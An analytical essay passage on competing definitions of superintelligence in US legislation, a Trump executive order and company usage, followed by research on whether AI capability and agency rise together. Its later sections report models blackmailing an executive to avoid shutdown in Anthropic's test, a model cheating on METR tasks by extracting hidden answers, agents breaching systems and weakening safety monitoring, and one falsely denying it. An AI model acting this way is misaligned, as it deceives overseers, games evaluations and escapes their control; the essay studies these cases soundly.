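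Six days later, President Donald Trump issued *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order uses the definition in an existing statute, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

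| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sanders–Casar bill (sponsors' summary) | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Artificial superintelligence | Artificial superintelligence | Super Intelligence |
| Capability | Matches or exceeds humans across most domains or tasks | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, *or* could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Can make predictions, recommendations or decisions |
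| Autonomy | Required: long stretches, open-ended environments, broad objectives | Not required | Not required |
| Self-modification | Required, at least as a potential | Not in the definition, but a banned "precursor" | Not required |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | Count | Count, under the test of cognitive performance | No such clause |
| Who sets the objectives | People, under the bill's definition of AI | Not specified | People |
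| Main effect | Compulsory testing of large models | A ban | New vocabulary |

None of the definitions requires a system to have goals of its own. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to describing an agent, but a customer could set the "broad objectives" it mentions.

### Autonomy in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts an AI as superintelligent only if it is autonomous, broadly capable and potentially able to modify itself. At first sight, this excludes both a brilliant system that only answers questions and a mediocre one that runs for months.

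The clause about easy modification weakens the autonomy requirement considerably. If connecting a model to a browser and leaving it running counts as an easy modification, almost any very capable model would meet the requirement. The drafters had good reason to include it, because otherwise a company could avoid the definition by selling the model and leaving customers to make it autonomous. But the clause makes the definition depend more on capability than it appears to.

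The self-modification requirement is then mainly what separates superintelligence from other capable AI, and it is loosely worded. A system only has to "potentially exhibit" the capacity to change its own functions, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". Competent testers could easily disagree about whether a model that writes excellent software meets that standard.

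The duty to take part in testing depends on the amount of computing power used in training, so this vagueness doesn't affect who has to obey the law. The definition matters when the Department of Energy advises Congress, because the department would have to assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and, if that seemed likely, propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation.

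The bill treats motivation and propensity separately from superintelligence. Its testing programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives, and a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes a system pursuing goals its designers or operators did not intend. A tester could therefore find that a highly capable model has no tendency to scheme, or that a much weaker model schemes often.

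The definition of loss of control is less careful, because it also covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". That puts a shopping agent that orders the wrong size of shoes, which is a failure of capability, in the same category as a system that tries to disable an off switch, which may be evidence of a dangerous motivation.

#### Goals that nobody defined

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, like the older statute, defines AI in terms of "human-defined objectives", but it also addresses the possibility that some systems will pursue goals nobody intended. On a very strict reading, a machine that had acquired its own goals would not be AI, so it could not be artificial superintelligence either.

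A court would probably avoid that result, because the statute covers a system that "can" work towards objectives set by people, and a machine doesn't lose that ability by acquiring other aims. So a system can meet the definition even if people don't control everything it pursues.

Other lawmakers have dropped the phrase, which comes from a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. The OECD changed the wording to "explicit or implicit objectives" in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act uses the same wording. An implicit objective might be one that a system has learned from its training data without anyone writing it down. The newer wording fits the debate about motivation better because it doesn't specify where an objective came from.

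### Capability in the Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar's definition shares several phrases with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, including "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". They seem to have adopted its capability requirement but left out autonomy and self-modification. They also replaced "most domains or tasks" with "a broad range", which is probably easier to satisfy.

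Their alternative test, the ability to disempower humanity, is also about capability. It would cover a system that could plan and carry out a coup on someone's orders, even if it had no tendency to attempt one itself.

The main test in Sanders's bill is how well a machine thinks, but his own explanation puts more weight on autonomy. In an Associated Press interview that appeared in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), he asked whether people really wanted a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control" once it became smarter than they were.

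A reasonable argument for drafting the bill this way is that regulators can measure capability before anyone deploys a system, while a customer can add autonomy afterwards in an afternoon. Laws on explosives similarly restrict who may own them without requiring evidence of a plot. The word "could" doesn't show whether Sanders had this argument in mind or simply assumed that a smarter machine would be more independent.

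The drawback of this approach is that it bans tools along with agents. If Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI worked as intended, it would match human experts across a broad range of subjects, so building it would be a crime under the sponsors' summary, even though it had no goals. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, Bengio could at least argue that the system could not easily be modified into an agent, but he would have some trouble with that argument because a simple program would be enough to make it one.

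#### Matching people or exceeding them

The Associated Press and Roll Call describe the Sanders–Casar threshold as AI that exceeds human cognition, whereas the sponsors' summary uses "match or exceed". Sanders and Casar had announced their proposal earlier in September, so the summary may not follow the final bill word for word. The difference matters a great deal because leading chatbots already match people across a broad range of tasks, but it is easier to argue that they don't yet exceed them.

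Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This objection is strong for the precursor characteristics, since any chatbot that can play poker can bluff and so has some capacity to deceive humans. A law aimed at propensity would be narrower, because it would depend on how often a system deceives the people it works for when nobody has told it to.

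Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. So he and Sanders don't seem to want to ban ordinary chatbots. To write that intention into law, they would need a higher threshold or a list of precursors with a minimum level for each.

### Three systems under each definition

The examples in the table below show the differences. The theorem prover finds proofs better than any mathematician, but it does nothing else and stops when it has finished. The chatbot matches skilled adults in most subjects, but it has no tools and answers one message at a time. The weak agent is a shopping agent that runs for a week without supervision and makes frequent mistakes.

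| System | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sanders–Casar bill (sponsors' summary) | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman theorem prover | No. It works in one domain and has no autonomy | Probably not, though mathematics contains many tasks | Yes |
| General chatbot | Not as sold. Perhaps, if a developer could easily make it autonomous and able to change itself | Yes | Yes |
| Weak autonomous agent | No. It lacks broad capability | No, though lying to a shop might count as a precursor | Yes |

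Under the usual research definition, none of the three is a superintelligence, because none far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work.

It is less clear than it looks whether the Sanders–Casar wording excludes the theorem prover, because it refers to "domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that proving results in algebra, checking software and testing the security of codes are a broad range of tasks, and the developer would answer that they are all mathematics.

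Because of the autonomy requirement, the chatbot might be legal under one bill and criminal under the other, although its abilities are the same in both cases. The result would also depend on what the Department of Energy or a court regarded as an easy change.

Of the three, only the shopping agent has much autonomy, and neither bill counts it as superintelligence. That is the right result if the word is to keep its research meaning, but it also means that a law on superintelligence can't deal with every risk from autonomous systems. If the agent ran on a small model, its developer would not even have to take part in the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme.

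The executive order covers all three systems and many others. A spam filter probably also counts as Super Intelligence under the order, because it predicts which messages are junk for an objective that people chose.

### How the renaming came about

Trump had used the new name at the United Nations General Assembly a week before the order. According to Roll Call, he objected that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also told the audience that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", describing it as something a country possesses, not something with plans of its own.

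*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump then ran a poll on Truth Social, his social network. More than 50,000 people voted, and 65% preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence". The order cites no other consultation.

The order's introduction is entirely about capability. It describes frontier systems as tools that "increasingly amplify human ingenuity" and help people achieve things that were previously impossible. But the definition that follows sets no minimum level of capability. The renaming therefore removes the threshold that made superintelligence a separate category, but it doesn't confuse intelligence with agency.

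Most of the legal consequences are still to come. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, Dickey explains that the order does not change statutes, existing regulations or contracts. Organisations may therefore see "SI" in federal documents while state laws and their own contracts refer to "AI". If a federal form asked a hospital to list its SI systems, the hospital would have to include the software that predicts missed appointments, but an administrator who knew only the research meaning of the term would write "none".

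The law firm Wiley warns in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that federal vocabulary could diverge from that of international technical standards and company compliance programmes, which use "AI". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes voluntary AI standards, has begun to adopt the new term.

### How people have received it

In October, the State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but kept the old wording in legal language and historical records. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) is based on an internal cable.

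Trump has called people who still use the term "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies have mostly complied with the change to "Super Intelligence", but that some use both that term and "AI" on the same page. The State Department describes Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced awards for research in Super Intelligence, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names, such as MAESTRO, the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization.

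California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an opposing order the day after Trump signed his. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced that the state would permanently call the technology artificial intelligence. Newsom added that super intelligence was "clearly not coming from the White House". Giella reports that the order binds state agencies regardless of which term the federal government uses.

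Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, made a more useful objection in early December. He predicted that Congress would keep calling the technology AI, except when it meant a frontier language model "close to" or past "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu wants the word to mark a level of capability, as researchers do, and his condition doesn't mention autonomy or goals. Some experts have similarly called the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

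The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to submit a proposed statutory definition of Super Intelligence. No proposal had become public by 6 December, when Giella's article still gave the definition borrowed from the older statute. Kratsios may have submitted one privately, since the order requires him to submit the wording, not to publish it. Congress would still have to pass a law to change the statute's definition of AI.

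If the new usage spreads, it will make some arguments harder to follow. Sanders wants to ban a class of very capable systems, while the White House has invited children to explore a technology that includes today's chatbots. A voter who hears both called "superintelligence" might reasonably conclude that the two sides disagree about the same thing. Polls that ask about "super intelligence" without defining it will also be harder to compare with earlier ones.

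### Who sets the goals in company usage

Companies were using the word for their own purposes well before the order. They usually keep the idea of great capability and add an adjective that describes whom the system will serve.

In a July 2025 letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed giving everyone a superintelligence that would help them pursue what they value in their own lives. He said others in the industry instead wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. In Zuckerberg's picture, the system supplies the ability to reach goals that each user sets.

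This leaves out Meta's role. Before a user types anything, the company has trained the system, chosen its default behaviour and decided which requests it will refuse. Users also can't all get what they want. If two people are trying to rent the same flat, at least one personal superintelligence will fail, or the two systems will have to bargain in ways that neither user may understand.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has sounded much less confident that people will stay in charge. Giella quotes his remark that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Taken alone, the remark gives capability as the only reason for losing control, but Wang had just mentioned "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". That is a better reason to worry, because people might not understand or approve the changes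 a system made to itself. The two Meta executives may be discussing different stages of the technology, but a user can hardly direct a superintelligence that humanity can't control.

Microsoft's version is more restrictive. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's AI division, introduced the phrase "humanist superintelligence" for very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, is aimed at particular problems and tends to be specific to one field. One of his main examples was medical diagnosis. He contrasted this kind of AI with an unbounded entity that has a high degree of autonomy.

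People set the goals here too, but the developer also limits how broadly and independently the system can pursue them. A superhuman diagnostician that knew nothing about law or engineering would not be a superintelligence in the research sense, because it would lack generality. Suleyman has therefore kept the word while giving up generality and autonomy, two properties that make researchers nervous. This may well be a sensible engineering plan, and it resembles Eric Drexler's proposal for separate AI services, but competitors can decline to follow it.

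"Personal" and "humanist" are promises about whose purposes the finished system will serve, and a tester could not check either one against a definition. The companies do at least treat the question of whose purposes a system serves as separate from its capability, which is why they need the adjective.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Its signatories include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

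The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Like the research definition, this covers only capability. The preamble doesn't specify who would set the system's goals, or whether it would have any of its own.

However, the preamble does contrast superintelligence with "innovative AI tools", which may suggest to readers that a superintelligence can't be a tool. It then lists concerns that depend on different properties. Superhuman tools that do exactly what their owners want could make people economically obsolete. Losing control to a machine requires the machine to have some autonomy. Human extinction could happen with or without machine autonomy, since a person might use a superhuman tool to design a pathogen.

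The prohibition could also allow the kind of system Bengio hopes to build. If Scientist AI became superhuman, it would fall under the description, but its developers could try to satisfy the conditions by showing that it had no goals. Bengio can therefore support the statement and his own project without contradiction. Under Sanders and Casar's permanent ban, evidence that the system had no goals would make no difference.

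| Usage | Capability | Who sets the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's "personal superintelligence" | Very high, with no exact threshold | Each user, within limits that Meta chooses |
| Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" | Very high, mainly in particular fields | People, while the developer limits autonomy |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Above all humans in essentially all cognitive tasks | Left open |
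| Executive order | Any level | People, by definition |

The word "superintelligence" alone therefore gives little information about motives. A reader has to look for them in the adjective, the surrounding argument or the small print. Someone who has read only the statement may misunderstand what Microsoft is announcing.

### Whether talk of agents hides the people responsible

Some critics object to describing AI systems as things that might take control. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell raised this objection in March 2023, in reply to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The letter had asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and had referred to "powerful digital minds".

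The four researchers answered that such language exaggerates what the systems can do and attributes agency to them, when their builders should be held accountable. They wanted regulators to focus on harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. *AI Narrative Breakdown* makes much the same objection to talk of independent agents.

Wang's remark is a good example of what they mean. He helps run AI development at Meta, which is trying to build superintelligence. Yet the sentence Giella quotes describes humanity as failing to maintain control and doesn't mention any company. A reader could easily forget that Meta has a choice about what it builds.

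The mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives the objection some practical support. When participants who had blamed the AI divided the blame again, they often moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user. A company that encourages the public to see its product as an independent agent could therefore pay less for the damage.

People who worry about loss of control reply that they can describe a machine's behaviour without excusing its makers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, refers to systems that scheme and pursue unintended goals, but it places every obligation on the people and companies who design, produce, own or substantially modify them, and makes the developer pay the fine. Sanders uses the same fear as a reason to hold executives responsible. He told reporters that if AI leaders admit they are losing control, letting them continue is "irresponsible".

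They also have a practical reason for describing what the system did. Developers sometimes find that a model has taken steps nobody requested, as OpenAI did when o1 escaped its test environment. An investigator who asked only who had deployed the model would learn whom to fine, but not why the model took those steps or whether more training would prevent them. If a system permanently escaped human control, knowing which company had built it would help little.

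The critics could answer that a developer will use such descriptions to argue in its defence that its system surprised it. That defence is weaker when the developer has spent years warning the public about loss of control, because the warnings show that it knew of the danger.

Gebru and her colleagues are right to object to sentences in which AI "arrives" or "takes over" as if nobody had built it, but that isn't a reason to stop describing how the systems behave. In the jurors' case of the slow restaurant website, a fair account would say that the agent deleted the records although nobody had told it to, and that the company had given it the power to delete them.

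## Whether capability and agency rise together in AI systems

When an AI agent deletes records nobody asked it to delete, the cause may be poor skill, loose supervision or a bad disposition, and it is rarely possible to tell which from one incident. Tests of AI systems can separate these causes better, but many people misunderstand what the most famous one measures.

### What a time horizon measures

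METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a large set of software tasks and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. It then fits a curve to predict a model's chance of success on a task from how long the task takes people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

The length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described this as AI "getting twice as good", which isn't the same thing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the time horizon is not how long an agent can work alone, though some people read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might need only ten hours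 for a task that takes a person 40 hours. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a 1,000-hour task, even if an agent would have to run for days to finish them.

A time horizon is mainly a measure of capability, with some agency mixed in. METR's typical long task is repairing a complex program in which each fix reveals a new problem, and a system that lost track of its goal would fail. Shorter tasks need much less agency. A system that gives one immediate answer has almost no autonomy, but it still has a time horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested an OpenAI model that had to answer without writing out its reasoning first, and estimated that its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

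METR published its latest update on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected that by the end of the year the best model would finish tasks that take a person about 24 hours.

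The exact time horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had often guessed how long a person would need for them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

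The length of task that an agent completes half the time is also a poor guide to how long anyone should leave it alone. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a METR report from May 2026 that put this length at about 12 hours for the best public models, but at only about an hour and a half for an 80% success rate.

The figures are lower still for real work. METR's original tasks have answers that software can check, unlike most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives OpenAI's figure as about 16 minutes, after an adjustment, and Google's as nine minutes.

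Other results point the same way:

- OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks of one kind, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.
- METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
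- The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own employees' work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capability index, as Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports.

An agent might fail at such work because it lacks a skill, lacks background a colleague would have, or has the skill but doesn't use it, and its success rate doesn't show which reason applies.

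### How much of its skill a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, devised a way to isolate unused skill. They measure goal-directedness by comparing what a model achieves with what its own skills would allow:

GD = (E[R<sub>π</sub>] − E[R<sub>π₀</sub>]) / (max E[R<sub>π*</sub>] − E[R<sub>π₀</sub>])

- E[R<sub>π</sub>] is the score that the model achieves on average.
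- E[R<sub>π₀</sub>] is the average score from choosing actions at random.
- max E[R<sub>π*</sub>] is the best average score that anything with the model's level of skill could achieve.

Here are three invented models attempting the same task.

| Model | Random play | Full use of its skill | Actual score | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able but half-hearted | 10 | 90 | 50 | (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5 |
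| Weak but thorough | 10 | 42 | 42 | (42 − 10) / (42 − 10) = 1 |
| Able and working against the goal | 10 | 90 | 2 | (2 − 10) / (90 − 10) = −0.1 |

The first model has the highest score of the three, but it covers only half the distance between random play and its own best, and the second model is more goal-directed. The third would be the saboteur from the discussion of Legg and Hutter's definition. Their formula gave the saboteur zero, the same as a store of knowledge that never acts, but a negative result here shows that something is pushing the score below chance.

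#### Estimating what a model could do

Nobody can directly observe how well a model would perform if it fully used its skill, so Everitt and colleagues estimate this by breaking a task into parts and testing each part alone. In their simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 cm and the average of sixteen by 0.2 cm.

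The researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The simulated tower shows what the model could achieve if it measured as accurately while building as it did when measuring was its only task. Other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build the towers while random errors and extracts from Wikipedia interrupted the work.

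Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. No model appeared fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the researchers couldn't rule it out. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them.

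Everitt and colleagues found no strong relationship between a model's capability and its goal-directedness, meaning how fully it uses the skills it has. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified set of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on that second task but still scored very high for goal-directedness, because they did about as well as their skills allowed.

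The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the test measures a fairly stable trait. The ranking also largely matched how willing the models were to rebuild a fallen tower. Instructions had only a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its estimated best.

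#### Limits of the block tests

This is the most direct evidence that capability and agency need not rise together in language models, but it comes from testing eight models in a toy world with at most five blocks in the main tasks. The researchers had to leave out models that reason at length before acting, the predecessors of today's agents, because these kept making up the environment's replies. The two most goal-directed models were also the newest tested, so the results are compatible with goal-directedness rising from one generation to the next.

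The method also assumes that a model uses more of its ability on a small task than on a large one. If it underuses its ability on both, the method will underestimate its skill and overestimate its goal-directedness. The tests measure only a model's pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may lack goal-directedness, or its developers may have trained it to finish quickly, in which case it is still goal-directed, but toward a different goal.

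That last problem gets worse as models improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of what a system is pursuing, because a capable system with a bad objective could behave helpfully to further its own ends. It therefore examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. If the warning is right, a score of 1 on Everitt and colleagues' test would show that a model had put all its skill into the task, but not why it had done so.

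### The mathematics results

In late 2026, AI systems were working on far harder problems than block towers. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. A start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider.

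These systems are a good place to check whether high capability brings agency with it. Their results show a large advance in capability, since human experts had failed at these problems for years. They also show an advance in autonomy, though a less even one. Three days is a long time for a system to work on a single problem, but a short proof could come from either a short run or a long one, so its length doesn't show how long the system worked.

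They are also some evidence about goal-directedness. A system that gave up after one measurement, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did, would make little progress on a conjecture that takes three days to prove. But nobody can use Everitt and colleagues' method to score the system that found the proof, because that would require knowing how well it could have done with full use of its skill. It might have been able to find the proof on the first day.

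The results provide no evidence about the systems' motivation. People chose the problems, and companies had their own reasons for choosing famous ones. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, complained that AI companies were treating such problems as a benchmark. It would be evidence of motivation if, for example, a system dropped the conjecture its developers had set and took up another, or carried on after they had told it to stop. A correct proof can't show whether the system would do either.

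Research inside AI companies follows a similar division of labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct its work, set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Anthropic's blackmail test

To test a model's motivation, researchers have to put it in a situation where its aims and its instructions might conflict. The best-known attempt is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. They tested 16 models from several companies.

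In the main scenario, the model manages email for a fictional company, and its instructions give it the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The emails it reads show that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that has a different goal, and that he is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to blackmail him, but the researchers deliberately left it few other ways to prevent the replacement.

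| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta), adapted scenario | 12% |
| o3 (OpenAI), adapted scenario | 9% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI), adapted scenario | 1% |

The blackmail rates don't follow capability. OpenAI's o3 was one of the strongest models of its day and rarely blackmailed anyone, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was smaller and cheaper than Google's best model, did so almost every time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic rewrote the scenario for the last three models. OpenAI had also trained its reasoning models to consider safety rules before answering, which may explain part of the difference. If so, that part came from training rather than capability.

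The researchers also varied the scenario and found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals could lead to harmful behaviour on its own. With neither, the behaviour almost disappeared. Direct instructions against it reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

#### How the press described it

TechCrunch reported in its headline that most AI models "will resort to blackmail", and Fortune's headline gave the 96% rate for when models' "goals or existence" were under threat. Both are roughly accurate about the test. But a reader who saw only Fortune's headline could easily think 96% was the chance of blackmail in ordinary use. Anthropic had said it knew of no such case in real use.

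The phrase "existence is threatened" also suggests a creature that fears death, but a model could take the same action for the instrumental reasons Bostrom described. People who tend to see a machine with feelings as more independent will probably assume the model is afraid.

#### The chimpanzee comparison

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised this whole line of research a few weeks later in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers who wanted the apes to talk read too much into a few striking exchanges. The paper argues that studies of AI "scheming" were repeating the mistake by relying on anecdotes, describing behaviour in words that imply human motives, and testing no clear theory of what scheming is. Summerfield and colleagues wanted the research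 to continue with better controls and more careful language.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic's study, because it reports rates over repeated runs instead of one memorable conversation and changes the threat and the goal separately. The criticism of motive words is harder to answer. A rate of 96% establishes a propensity in one scenario, but at least three explanations fit it. The model may have been pursuing its assigned goal, it may have learned in training to protect itself, or it may have continued the story as readers would expect, since an email about an affair and another about a shutdown make blackmail the obvious next event.

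Another result counts against the simplest version of the last explanation, that the model is playing along with a story it takes to be invented. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. A model that was only playing along should have blackmailed him more often when it thought the situation was a test. Still, a model that says it believes the situation is real could be following a familiar plot. The result also suggests that testers may see better behaviour than users will. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

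#### A better test of deception

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows that one suspicious result is little proof that a system aims to deceive. A system might flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and deny trading a quarter of the time, even though nothing in it aims to deceive anyone.

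Shkolnikov suggests comparing two kinds of false statement. Denying a trade that happened protects the model's gains, while confessing to one that never happened gains it nothing. If a model prefers only the useful falsehood, the benefit of misleading someone is probably influencing it. Experiments on two families of open-weight models produced mixed results. Some behaviour that looked deceptive was not influenced by that benefit, but in other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for deceiving them.

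Even then, the objective may have come from the prompt or the training data. Shkolnikov objects to treating a role's goal as the model's own when researchers assigned the role. On that view, Anthropic's main scenario is evidence about what models will do for a goal that somebody gave them. This matters a great deal to anyone asking whether AI systems have ultimate aims of their own, but much less to the executive in the scenario, because the email is the same either way.

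### Cheating and overreach in 2026

Later evidence comes from models that misbehaved during ordinary tests and work. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would be.

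A model's propensity to cheat can distort a measurement of its capability. If the testers count a cheating run as a success, the model seems able to do tasks it may not be able to do honestly. If they count it as a failure, they may miss a skill that the model had but didn't need. METR adds that prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed trait. In its later evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) kept capability separate from alignment, assessing how far the model could speed up AI research and stating that it did not attempt to assess the model's alignment.

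OpenAI had also published 19 cases from its own systems by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune. One of its agents breached an Australian government health portal in June. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to the company's report on a breach of its own research infrastructure on 19 July, during a set of evaluations called ExploitGym. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

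According to ABC News, OpenAI said the two October cases could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were trying too hard to finish their work, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence would also fit the cheating. It would explain the false denial less easily, unless the agent was also protecting its chance of finishing.

If OpenAI's tentative explanation is right, the agents were too goal-directed for the limits around them, rather than secretly ambitious. Everitt and colleagues had described this danger in 2025, noting that many ethical rules ask people to pursue a goal only partly, for example to make money but not by fraud. The models they tested mostly had too little goal-directedness and stopped too early.

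Goal-directedness has probably risen along with capability since then, but the 19 cases aren't enough to establish this because they don't give a rate. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and more people were using more agents for longer, so the number of incidents could have grown even if each agent had become better behaved. A more capable agent with the same persistence can also do more damage, because more of its attempts to get round an obstacle succeed.

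### Products, training and necessity

Capability and agency are linked in current AI products. Companies sell their strongest models as agents, partly because customers prefer agents to tools that wait for approval. Scores on METR's long tasks also depend on both skill and persistence. Anyone who judges AI by these products and METR's charts will therefore see capability and agency rise together.

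Much of this comes from training. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for success, has driven the recent gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America. A developer who rewards a system for finishing long tasks is likely to make it both more skilled and more persistent. If the system can earn that reward by cheating, it may learn to cheat. But the developer can choose different rewards. The spread in blackmail rates, from 1% to 96%, suggests that such choices make a large difference, even allowing for the changes to the scenario.

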